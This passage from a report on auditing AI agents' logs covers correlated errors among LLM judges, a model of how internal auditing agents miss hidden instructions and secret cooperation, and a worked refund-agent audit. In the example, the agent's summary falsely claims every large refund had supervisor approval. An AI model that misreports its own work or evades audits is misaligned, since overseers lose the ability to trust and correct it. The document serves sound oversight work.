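Correlations of this size occur in practice. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.99% for independent models of the same accuracy.

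Shared errors are a particular problem when one model reads another's log. The log contains whatever misled the first model, such as the supplier's note, so it can mislead the second model too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Judges in that study overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. If the purchasing agent misreads a table of prices, a related model may misread it the same way and report that the invoice matches.

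Changing the vendor may help less than the second scale implies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Errors by leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

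The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the small models make many more mistakes. These tests didn't involve logs, but they suggest that an auditor should measure how often two models fail together instead of inferring it from their vendors.

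### Where the 5.9% comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that the internal audit would find and report 5.9% of the hidden instructions and duplicate invoices that the purchasing agent had missed. This figure comes from a model whose parameters they chose, and they did not measure it on any agent.

The model comes from reliability engineering, where it describes backup systems that can fail from a common cause. If there are 1,000 faults and each agent misses 10% of them, the purchasing agent misses 100. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of these misses come from a weakness the two agents share, so the second agent misses those 90 as well. It catches an average of 9.9 of the other ten. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what its agent catches, so the team reports about 5.9 of the original 100.

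The result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when the shared portion varies from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%. The model also leaves out anything the human auditors might find themselves. An internal team that phoned a few suppliers could do far better than 5.9%.

In the model, the internal audit has a detection rate of zero for both the rewritten log and the secret cooperation. This result depends on the assumption that neither fault leaves a trace unless the records reveal tampering, but not on the 90% or the 60%. A colleague who had saved a copy of the log might still catch an operator who rewrote it carelessly.

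Taiko Toeda reran the calculations from the published code and found a problem with the figures for larger panels. Ghanem and Al-Bander used Kohli's panel to set one of their parameters, which gives a correlation of 0.4375 for reviewers from different vendors. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, two such reviewers both miss 4.9%. In the original model, no reviewer can catch certain faults, so a panel of nine still misses 4.6%. But the same correlation also fits a model in which faults vary in difficulty, and in that model a panel of nine misses 0.9%.

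The formula for the effective number is similarly limited because it measures the precision of the average verdict, whereas an audit may need only one reviewer out of nine to notice a fault. Telling the two models apart would require planting faults and testing panels of at least three reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose this experiment but have not run it.

Their model also has no term for false alarms, so an auditing agent that flagged every invoice would score perfectly. They therefore ask auditors to report the false alarm rate, if anyone has measured it, alongside the detection rate. Mohammadi's test of a support-desk judge also supports this precaution.

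### The lowest score or the auditor's judgement

The case for using the lowest score is that an attacker can choose where to attack. An operator who wants to hide an exception will rewrite the log if nobody can detect the change, however good the auditor's model is. An average would hide this weakness. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared several rules for combining the scores across all 64 combinations, using their model's detection rate for the hardest fault as the true value. The average was too high in 59 combinations, and the lowest score was too high in 17.

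Multiplying the three scores gave too much credit in only 10 cases, but it gave too little in 22, while using the lowest score gave too little in 15. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that avoiding overstatement is not enough to justify choosing the lowest score over other rules. They keep it partly because it is easy to read and points to the weakest score.

The rule also treats a 2 on one scale as equal to a 2 on another, which has not been established. For high-risk uses, Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum of 2 on every scale. In their model, the detection rate for the hardest fault is 45.8% at that minimum. An internal team with independent technology and attested records would score 1, 3 and 3 and fail the minimum, even though its detection rate is higher, at 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander now describe the minimums as placeholders and require auditors to publish all three scores with the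 overall grade.

Financial auditors have more room for judgement. A lack of independence means more work for them, but it doesn't cap the result. The PCAOB staff's *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* (2021) advises auditors to consider the factors that affect reliability in combination, and to supplement evidence from a weaker source with other evidence. Similarly, under the PCAOB's AS 1105, the more a company can influence the judgement of a specialist who works for it, such as an engineer who estimates how much ore a mine holds, the more persuasive the auditor's evidence about the specialist's work has to be.

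The financial auditor's approach works better for the duplicate invoice. The internal team could ask suppliers to send statements directly to it and look for payments that no supplier had requested. Those statements would be good evidence even if both agents had the same model, but the audit's grade would stay at 0. Under a literal reading of the grading procedure, even the evidence grade of an unsigned statement from a supplier would be 0, because the statement is neither a signed record nor a provider's log.

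The rewritten log is different because, if it is the only record that the agent flagged an invoice, a supplier's statement, a better model or a more independent auditor can't replace it. Financial auditing also has a few firm limits like this, such as the rule that inquiry alone is never enough evidence.

Judgement is also harder for an outsider to check. Two careful auditors may disagree about whether the suppliers' statements make up for a weak log, and a customer who reads only their opinions can't tell who is right. With the three scores, the customer can at least ask for the contract, the names of the models and a sample of the signed records, and regrade the audit.

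## A full test of a refund agent's log, worked with numbers

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit as a whole, but an auditor also has to choose which records to compare and how many entries to check. The following example and its figures are invented. An online retailer uses an agent to handle refunds, and the retailer's outside auditor wants to rely on the agent's log for October 2026.

The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order and decides whether to give a refund. Under the retailer's rules, it may refund up to $200 to the card used for the order if the customer returned the item within 30 days. A supervisor must approve larger refunds.

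### The claim and the records

Before looking at any results, the auditor and the retailer agree on a claim with three parts:

- The log contains at least 99% of the card refunds that the agent issued in October (completeness).
- At least 99% of its entries are for refunds that happened (occurrence).
- At least 99% of the entries for genuine refunds show the right amount, recipient and authority (accuracy).

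Authority here means the rule or approval that allowed the refund. Each part can receive one of Zhao's three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The auditor may use samples because this claim allows errors of up to 1%, unlike Zhao's claim about emails, which allowed no exceptions. The two sides agree on 95% confidence.

The auditor then lists the records and who writes them.

| Record | Writer | Contents |
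|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | The harness, which the support team runs | Refund number, time, amount, order, customer's name, and a reason in the model's words |
| Gateway log | The payments team's gateway, which passes refund requests to the processor | Refund number, time, amount, and a code for the card |
| Approvals log | The system in which supervisors approve large refunds | Supervisor, order, amount, time |
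| Processor's statement | The outside company that pays the refunds | Refund number, time, amount, card code, and the key that sent the request |

The harness gives each refund a number, which the gateway and the processor copy into their own records, so the auditor can match entries across them. Only the processor's record comes from outside the retailer. The retailer produced the other three, so the auditor can't assume that the gateway log is right when it disagrees with the agent's.

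KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) suggests that companies ask whether each agent has its own user ID, because shared accounts weaken the audit trail. The retailer's agent has its own key to the processor's system. The auditor confirms that no employee can use that key, because otherwise the processor's statement could mix employees' refunds with the agent's.

The auditor tests October's log directly instead of testing the controls over it, because the agent's software changed during the year. The retailer replaced the agent's harness in September and switched to a new model on 20 October, and nobody has tested the controls over either change. The auditor also examines the logging code so that later audits can build on the result.

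### Four places where the log can go wrong

The agent's log has the same four parts as a company report.

| Part of a company report | Counterpart in the agent's log | Test | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | The events the harness can observe | List every tool that can give a customer money, and use each one once | The harness does not log the tool that issues store credit |
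| Extraction logic | The code that captures and filters events | Read the code and feed it each kind of reply | The code drops a refund if the processor takes more than ten seconds to reply |
| Parameters | The dates, time zone and filters of the query | Rerun the query and inspect its settings | The query used the wrong time zone |
| Changes after export | Later edits, and summaries that the model writes | Compare the export with the stored log, and recalculate the summary | Nobody edited the export, but the summary contains a false statement |

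The claim covers only card refunds, so the missing store credits don't affect it. The ten-second limit affects the claim because the processor may pay a refund after the harness has stopped waiting. The auditor also notices that the code records a refund as "issued" when the processor replies "accepted", which means only that the request has arrived.

If the auditor had watched the agent for an afternoon instead of reading the code, and no replies had been slow, the auditor would have missed the ten-second limit. Feeding the code a deliberately slow reply reveals the limit immediately. The PCAOB warns in AS 1105 that observation provides evidence only about the time of the observation, and that being observed may affect how a process runs.

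The time zone error is easy to miss because it barely changes the total. The retailer's accounts use New York time, which in October is four hours behind the log's clock. A refund at 9 p.m. on 31 October therefore appears in the log at 1 a.m. on 1 November. The first export left out 61 refunds from the evening of 31 October and wrongly included 48 from the evening of 30 September. The corrected export has 9,731 entries instead of 9,718.

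The model writes a monthly summary for the finance team. October's summary includes the claim that supervisors approved every refund above $200. The auditor tests this claim rather than treating it as evidence. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett et al., 2026) recommends the same approach, describing AI outputs as "claims requiring validation". The guide was written for the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), whose framework many companies use to design their internal controls.

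### Whether the log is detailed enough

The retailer's log shows the amount of each refund but identifies the recipient only by name. Refunds must go back to the card that paid for the order, and a name doesn't show which card received the money. The harness saved the card codes, but the export left them out, so the auditor asks for a new export that includes them.

Authority is harder to test because the log's only evidence of it is a sentence the model wrote, such as "approved by supervisor". Nobody recorded an approval number, so the auditor has to match large refunds to the approvals log by order and amount. For smaller refunds, the authority is the 30-day rule, so the auditor needs the customer's message and the warehouse's record of the return.

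Emett lists what a company should be able to supply to an auditor or investigator when AI affects something significant. The list includes prompts, outputs, system messages, the model's version, its parameters and any plugins it used. These records would help the auditor reconstruct how the agent reached a decision, but the list doesn't include an approval number, so a retailer could keep everything on it and still be unable to show who approved a $900 refund.

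### Matching two logs to test completeness

As with the wholesaler's ledger, a sample from the agent's log can't reveal a refund that the log omits, so the auditor matches the agent's log against the gateway's in both directions.

| | Agent's log | Gateway log |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 9,731 | 9,812 |
| Also in the other log | 9,604 | 9,604 |
| Not in the other log | 127 | 208 |
| Of these, never paid | 31 | 12 |
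| Of these, genuine refunds | 96 | 196 |

The processor's website shows whether it paid a particular refund, and the auditor looks up all 335 unmatched entries there. In 31 cases, the processor could not pay because the customer had closed the card, but the harness had already logged the refund as issued. The 12 false entries in the gateway log came from tests by the payments team.

The genuine refunds were missing from the logs for other reasons. The gateway missed 96 because it writes nothing for about 15 minutes each night while it archives the day's file. Nearly all of the 196 missing from the agent's log had slow replies from the processor.

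Without the false entries, the agent's log has 9,700 refunds and the gateway's has 9,800. Both logs include 9,604 of these, so together they list 9,604 + 96 + 196 = 9,896 different refunds. The retailer proposes to give the auditor this combined list in place of the agent's log, so the auditor needs to know how many refunds are missing from both.

The auditor can estimate this with a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later see how many of a second catch have marks. Here, the agent's log contains 9,604 of the gateway's 9,800 refunds, or 98%. If the two logs miss refunds for unrelated reasons, the agent's log should also contain 98% of the refunds that the gateway missed. It contains 96 of those, so there should be about 98 in all, and about two are in neither log. The general formula gives the same answer:

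missing from both ≈ (only in first × only in second) / in both = 96 × 196 / 9,604 ≈ 2

The auditor had to remove the false entries first because they make the logs look worse at recording refunds than they are. Leaving them in would give 127 × 208 / 9,604, or nearly 3. Failed matches cause a larger error. If 50 refunds were in both logs but had mistyped numbers in one, each would count as two unmatched refunds. Correcting the numbers would leave 46 × 146 / 9,654, or about 0.7.

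The estimate also assumes that the two logs miss refunds for unrelated reasons. Slow replies and nightly archiving seem unrelated, though the auditor can't be sure. If the processor were especially slow around midnight, the same refunds would tend to be missing from both logs, and the estimate would be too low. It would be too high if refunds missing from one log were more likely than others to be in the other log.

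A shared outage is worse because it can't be detected from the figures. Suppose both logs write to the same storage system, which fails for three hours while the agent keeps issuing refunds. Neither log records those refunds, so the counts of 9,604, 96 and 196 stay the same no matter how many refunds are missing.

### The processor's statement

The auditor has meanwhile asked the processor for a list of every refund requested with the agent's key in October. The list arrives three weeks later and contains 9,936 refunds. It includes all 9,896 from the combined list and 40 others, which all date from the afternoon of 17 October. The payments team then finds that the storage system behind both logs had failed that afternoon.

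The estimate was 2 and the true figure was 40. The arithmetic was correct, but the two logs shared a weakness that nobody had told the auditor about.

The statement is better evidence than the combined logs because it came directly from an outside company, whose records don't depend on the retailer's storage. It also lets the auditor count the missing refunds instead of estimating them.

The statement may date each refund by when the processor paid it rather than when the agent requested it, which would move some refunds into the next month. If the statement carries a disclaimer, for example that recent figures are provisional, AS 1105 requires the auditor to consider how the disclaimer affects the statement's reliability.

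Sampling from the statement would have been enough to reveal the problem. The agent's log lacks 236 (196 + 40) of the 9,936 refunds. An auditor who picked 299 refunds at random from the statement and looked for each in the log would expect to find about seven missing. Picking 299 refunds from the log instead would reveal none of the missing ones.

### How many entries to check for accuracy

AS 1105 describes three ways to choose items for testing: taking all of them, specific ones, or a sample that represents the rest. The auditor uses all three here.

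A short program checks the amount and card code of all 9,700 genuine entries against both the statement and the original orders, and finds no differences. Checking every entry makes sense when the work needs no judgement and a program can do it.

The auditor next looks up all 412 refunds above $200 in the approvals log. Three have no approval, although the model wrote "approved by supervisor" for each, and the approvals system was working on those days. The summary for the finance team was therefore false. Under AS 1105, the auditor cannot apply this result to the smaller refunds, because she chose the 412 for their size and not at random.

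For the other 9,288, somebody has to read the customer's message and check the return, which takes about ten minutes per refund. The auditor samples these. Suppose that a share p of them has the wrong authority. The chance that one randomly chosen refund is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants this chance to be no more than 5%, so that a log with that many errors would rarely pass:

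(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides gives the smallest sample:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Error rate to rule out | Refunds to check, if none is wrong | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | about 50 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | about 100 hours |

The formula does not include the size of the log, so a random sample of 299 entries would also be enough for a log with a million entries.

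The auditor checks 299 refunds and finds no errors. If one had been wrong, the auditor would have needed a sample of 473 with no more than one error to rule out an error rate of 1%. Starting with 299 and continuing to 473 only if an error turns up gives a log with 1% errors two chances to pass, so it would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. An auditor who wants the option to extend the sample should plan for it beforehand and use larger samples.

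A clean sample can also miss errors concentrated in one group of orders. Suppose the agent applied the wrong return period to one brand and wrongly refunded 30 orders. A random sample of 299 has more than a one-in-three chance of including none of them. If the auditor knows that some brands have their own rules, testing a few refunds for each is a better use of time than enlarging the sample.

### The verdicts

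| Part of the claim | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The log has 9,700 of 9,936 refunds (97.6%) | Contradicted |
| Occurrence | 9,700 of 9,731 entries are genuine (99.7%) | Supported |
| Accuracy | No wrong amounts or cards, three missing approvals among 412 large refunds, no errors in a sample of 299 others | Supported at 95% confidence |

The log narrowly passes the accuracy test. The sample allows for errors in up to 1% of the 9,288 smaller refunds, or about 93. Adding the three unapproved refunds brings the total to 96, below the limit of 97. The auditor still reports those three separately because the approval rule should have stopped them.

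The combined list has 99.6% of the refunds, so it would have passed the completeness test and would be good enough for most purposes. But all 40 missing refunds are from one afternoon, so a customer who complained about a refund from that afternoon would find no record of it in either log.

The auditor therefore takes the list of refunds from the processor and uses the agent's log only for details the processor doesn't have. The auditor also tells the retailer about the ten-second limit, the misleading "issued" entries and the shared storage.

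### After a change of model, prompt or harness

The retailer will change its agent again before the next audit, and the auditor will want to know which of these tests still count.

| Earlier test | After a new model or prompt | After a new harness |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the logging code | Still valid if the model's calls are of kinds already tested | Repeat |
| Check of the query | Still valid for the query itself, but check the dates and filters each time | Repeat |
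| Sample of refunds for authority | Repeat | Repeat if the model now receives different information |
| Matching with the processor's statement | Repeat each month | Repeat each month |

The auditor can test the logging code once and then rely on benchmarking, as with the query behind the wholesaler's invoice list. But unchanged code can fail when a new model sends it a new kind of input, as happened when SWE-agent received several tool calls at once. If the refund agent's old model issued one refund at a time and the new one issues three in a single reply, the auditor has to test that case before relying on last year's result.

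The auditor can't carry forward a test of text that the model writes, because the model may describe two identical refunds differently, and a new model or prompt may change how often it writes "approved by supervisor" without grounds. In October's sample, about 116 of the 299 refunds came from after the switch to the new model on 20 October. With no errors among those 116, the auditor can rule out only error rates above about 2.5% for the new model. To rule out rates above 1%, the auditor would need 299 refunds from after the switch.

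A vendor may also update a model without the retailer choosing the change. Emett recommends evaluating significant changes before they affect operations, and notes that a company may need its vendor to agree to give notice. In one of the guide's illustrative cases, a legal team uses AI to find clauses in contracts. Accuracy falls after the vendor updates the software that reads scanned pages, and the team notices in a quarterly check and restores the old version within 24 hours. A quarterly check could have taken three months to catch the error, so a company that pays out money should check sooner. In another example, an agent posts accounting matches automatically, and the company samples its work after any change to the confidence threshold.

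A company can also reduce how much text needs repeated testing. In a briefing for corporate controllers, KPMG (2026) reports that early adopters are turning to AI tools that write code, because the code produces repeatable results that auditors can verify. The retailer could use a model to write a small program that copies the approval number from the approvals system into the log. This program would replace the sentence the model writes about each approval, and the auditor would test the program once.

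### Professional guidance on agents' output

An agent's log fits the definition of company-produced information, so paragraph .10 of AS 1105 already applies when an auditor uses the log as evidence. Guidance from 2026 covers how companies should control AI more than how auditors should test its records.

The COSO guide distinguishes relying on AI output from merely using it, though it does not use the term "company-produced information". A company relies on the output when the output is part of the evidence that a control works. The retailer is relying on the model's summary if its controller approves October's refunds after reading only that summary, but not if the controller first checks a sample against the approvals log and documents the review. A company that relies on the output must record the prompt, settings and model version, give reasons for its choice of sample, explain how it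 resolved exceptions, and store enough evidence to show that the control worked.

Emett also expects companies to set acceptable ranges for several kinds of AI error instead of a single pass or fail. The retailer's 1% limits are a simple version of this. The guide suggests comparing the outputs of independent models as one check, but this can miss errors because models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as Kohli and others have measured.

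The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, published a practice aid in October. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), the first part covers companies' use of AI, including how the quality and completeness of data affect whether an auditor can rely on an AI system. The AICPA plans to add more detail on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI, which the retailer's auditor would need most.

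The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has avoided detailed rules. *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* (Ho, 2026) quotes Michal Dusza, an SEC deputy chief accountant, as saying in June that the pace of change makes prescriptive guidance hard to write. Dusza asked what controls would let management and auditors rely on the huge volume of data AI consumes.

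On 3 December the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement on "super intelligence" in financial reporting. *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), a Chinese news report by 观点新媒体, summarizes it. Management remains responsible for the accounts and cannot pass that responsibility to a technology vendor. Companies should have people review more of a system's output until they have established its reliability. After that, they may stop checking every output as it appears, but they must keep human oversight. The retailer therefore can't blame the model's developer for the three unapproved refunds.

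The PCAOB is collecting views on how to update its standards for AI and setting up a formal process for new questions about AI in audits, according to CalCPA, the California accountants' society. Until those standards change, auditors have to work out for themselves how the general rules on evidence apply to AI agents.

If a retailer rents its agent from a vendor, the auditor should check that the vendor's SOC 1 report covers the logging code before relying on the report. KPMG warns that standard SOC 1 reports may not address the risks of agents, and that certificates for AI systems generally don't address the controls that matter for financial reporting.

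The second part of the AICPA's practice aid and the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which the UK regulator wrote for technical teams at audit firms, cover a separate issue, auditors' own use of AI. This guidance would apply if the retailer's auditor used an AI tool to read all 9,288 customer conversations instead of reading 299 in person. The FRC says such a tool can cover a whole population, but its result for each item may be less conclusive than traditional work. The tool would not show whether the retailer's log was complete.

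### Cost, privacy and the option of ignoring the log

Fifty hours is a lot of work for one month's refunds, most of them small. The auditor could check 59 refunds in about ten hours, but that would rule out only an error rate of 5% or more, which is about 464 wrong refunds out of 9,288. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the refunds are worth and what else the auditor knows. Emett advises companies to document their controls in proportion to the risk, aiming for "traceability, not paperwork". Matching the log with the processor's statement takes much less work, since a program can repeat it every month, and it revealed the most serious problem here.

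If the agent could not pay a refund until it had saved a record, the 40 refunds would not have gone unrecorded, but customers would have waited three hours for their money on 17 October. Shaw's service could record more than 50 decisions a second, which is fast enough for an agent that issues about 320 refunds a day.

Keeping and comparing more records also exposes more personal information. Customers mention illnesses and family problems when they ask for refunds. To match the logs, the auditor needs only the refund number, time, amount and card code, and can read conversations only for the sampled refunds. The processor should assign the card code at random. A fingerprint of the card number would be less safe, because somebody could calculate the fingerprint of every possible card number and look for a match.

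Some actions leave no outside record. The processor has no record of store credit the agent gives, so the auditor would have to compare the agent's log with the retailer's own voucher system. If the agent reads a customer's file without changing it, the only other record may be the database's access log, if somebody switched it on. Without a second record, an auditor can test the logging code with planted actions and check what the agent has permission to do. This gives some assurance that the harness would log such an action, but the auditor still can't show that it logged every one in October.

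For the total in the accounts, the auditor is right to ignore the agent's log altogether. The processor's statement is the best evidence of how much the processor paid out, and the auditor would gain nothing by testing a weaker record of the same payments.

But the statement can't show whether the agent followed the rules. It doesn't record the customer's reason, the date of the return or the supervisor's approval, and it omits every refund that the agent refused. If the agent wrongly turned away 500 customers, the processor's figures would still be correct even though the retailer owed those customers money. An auditor could start looking for them in the support inbox's complaints, but would need the agent's log to learn why it had refused the refunds.
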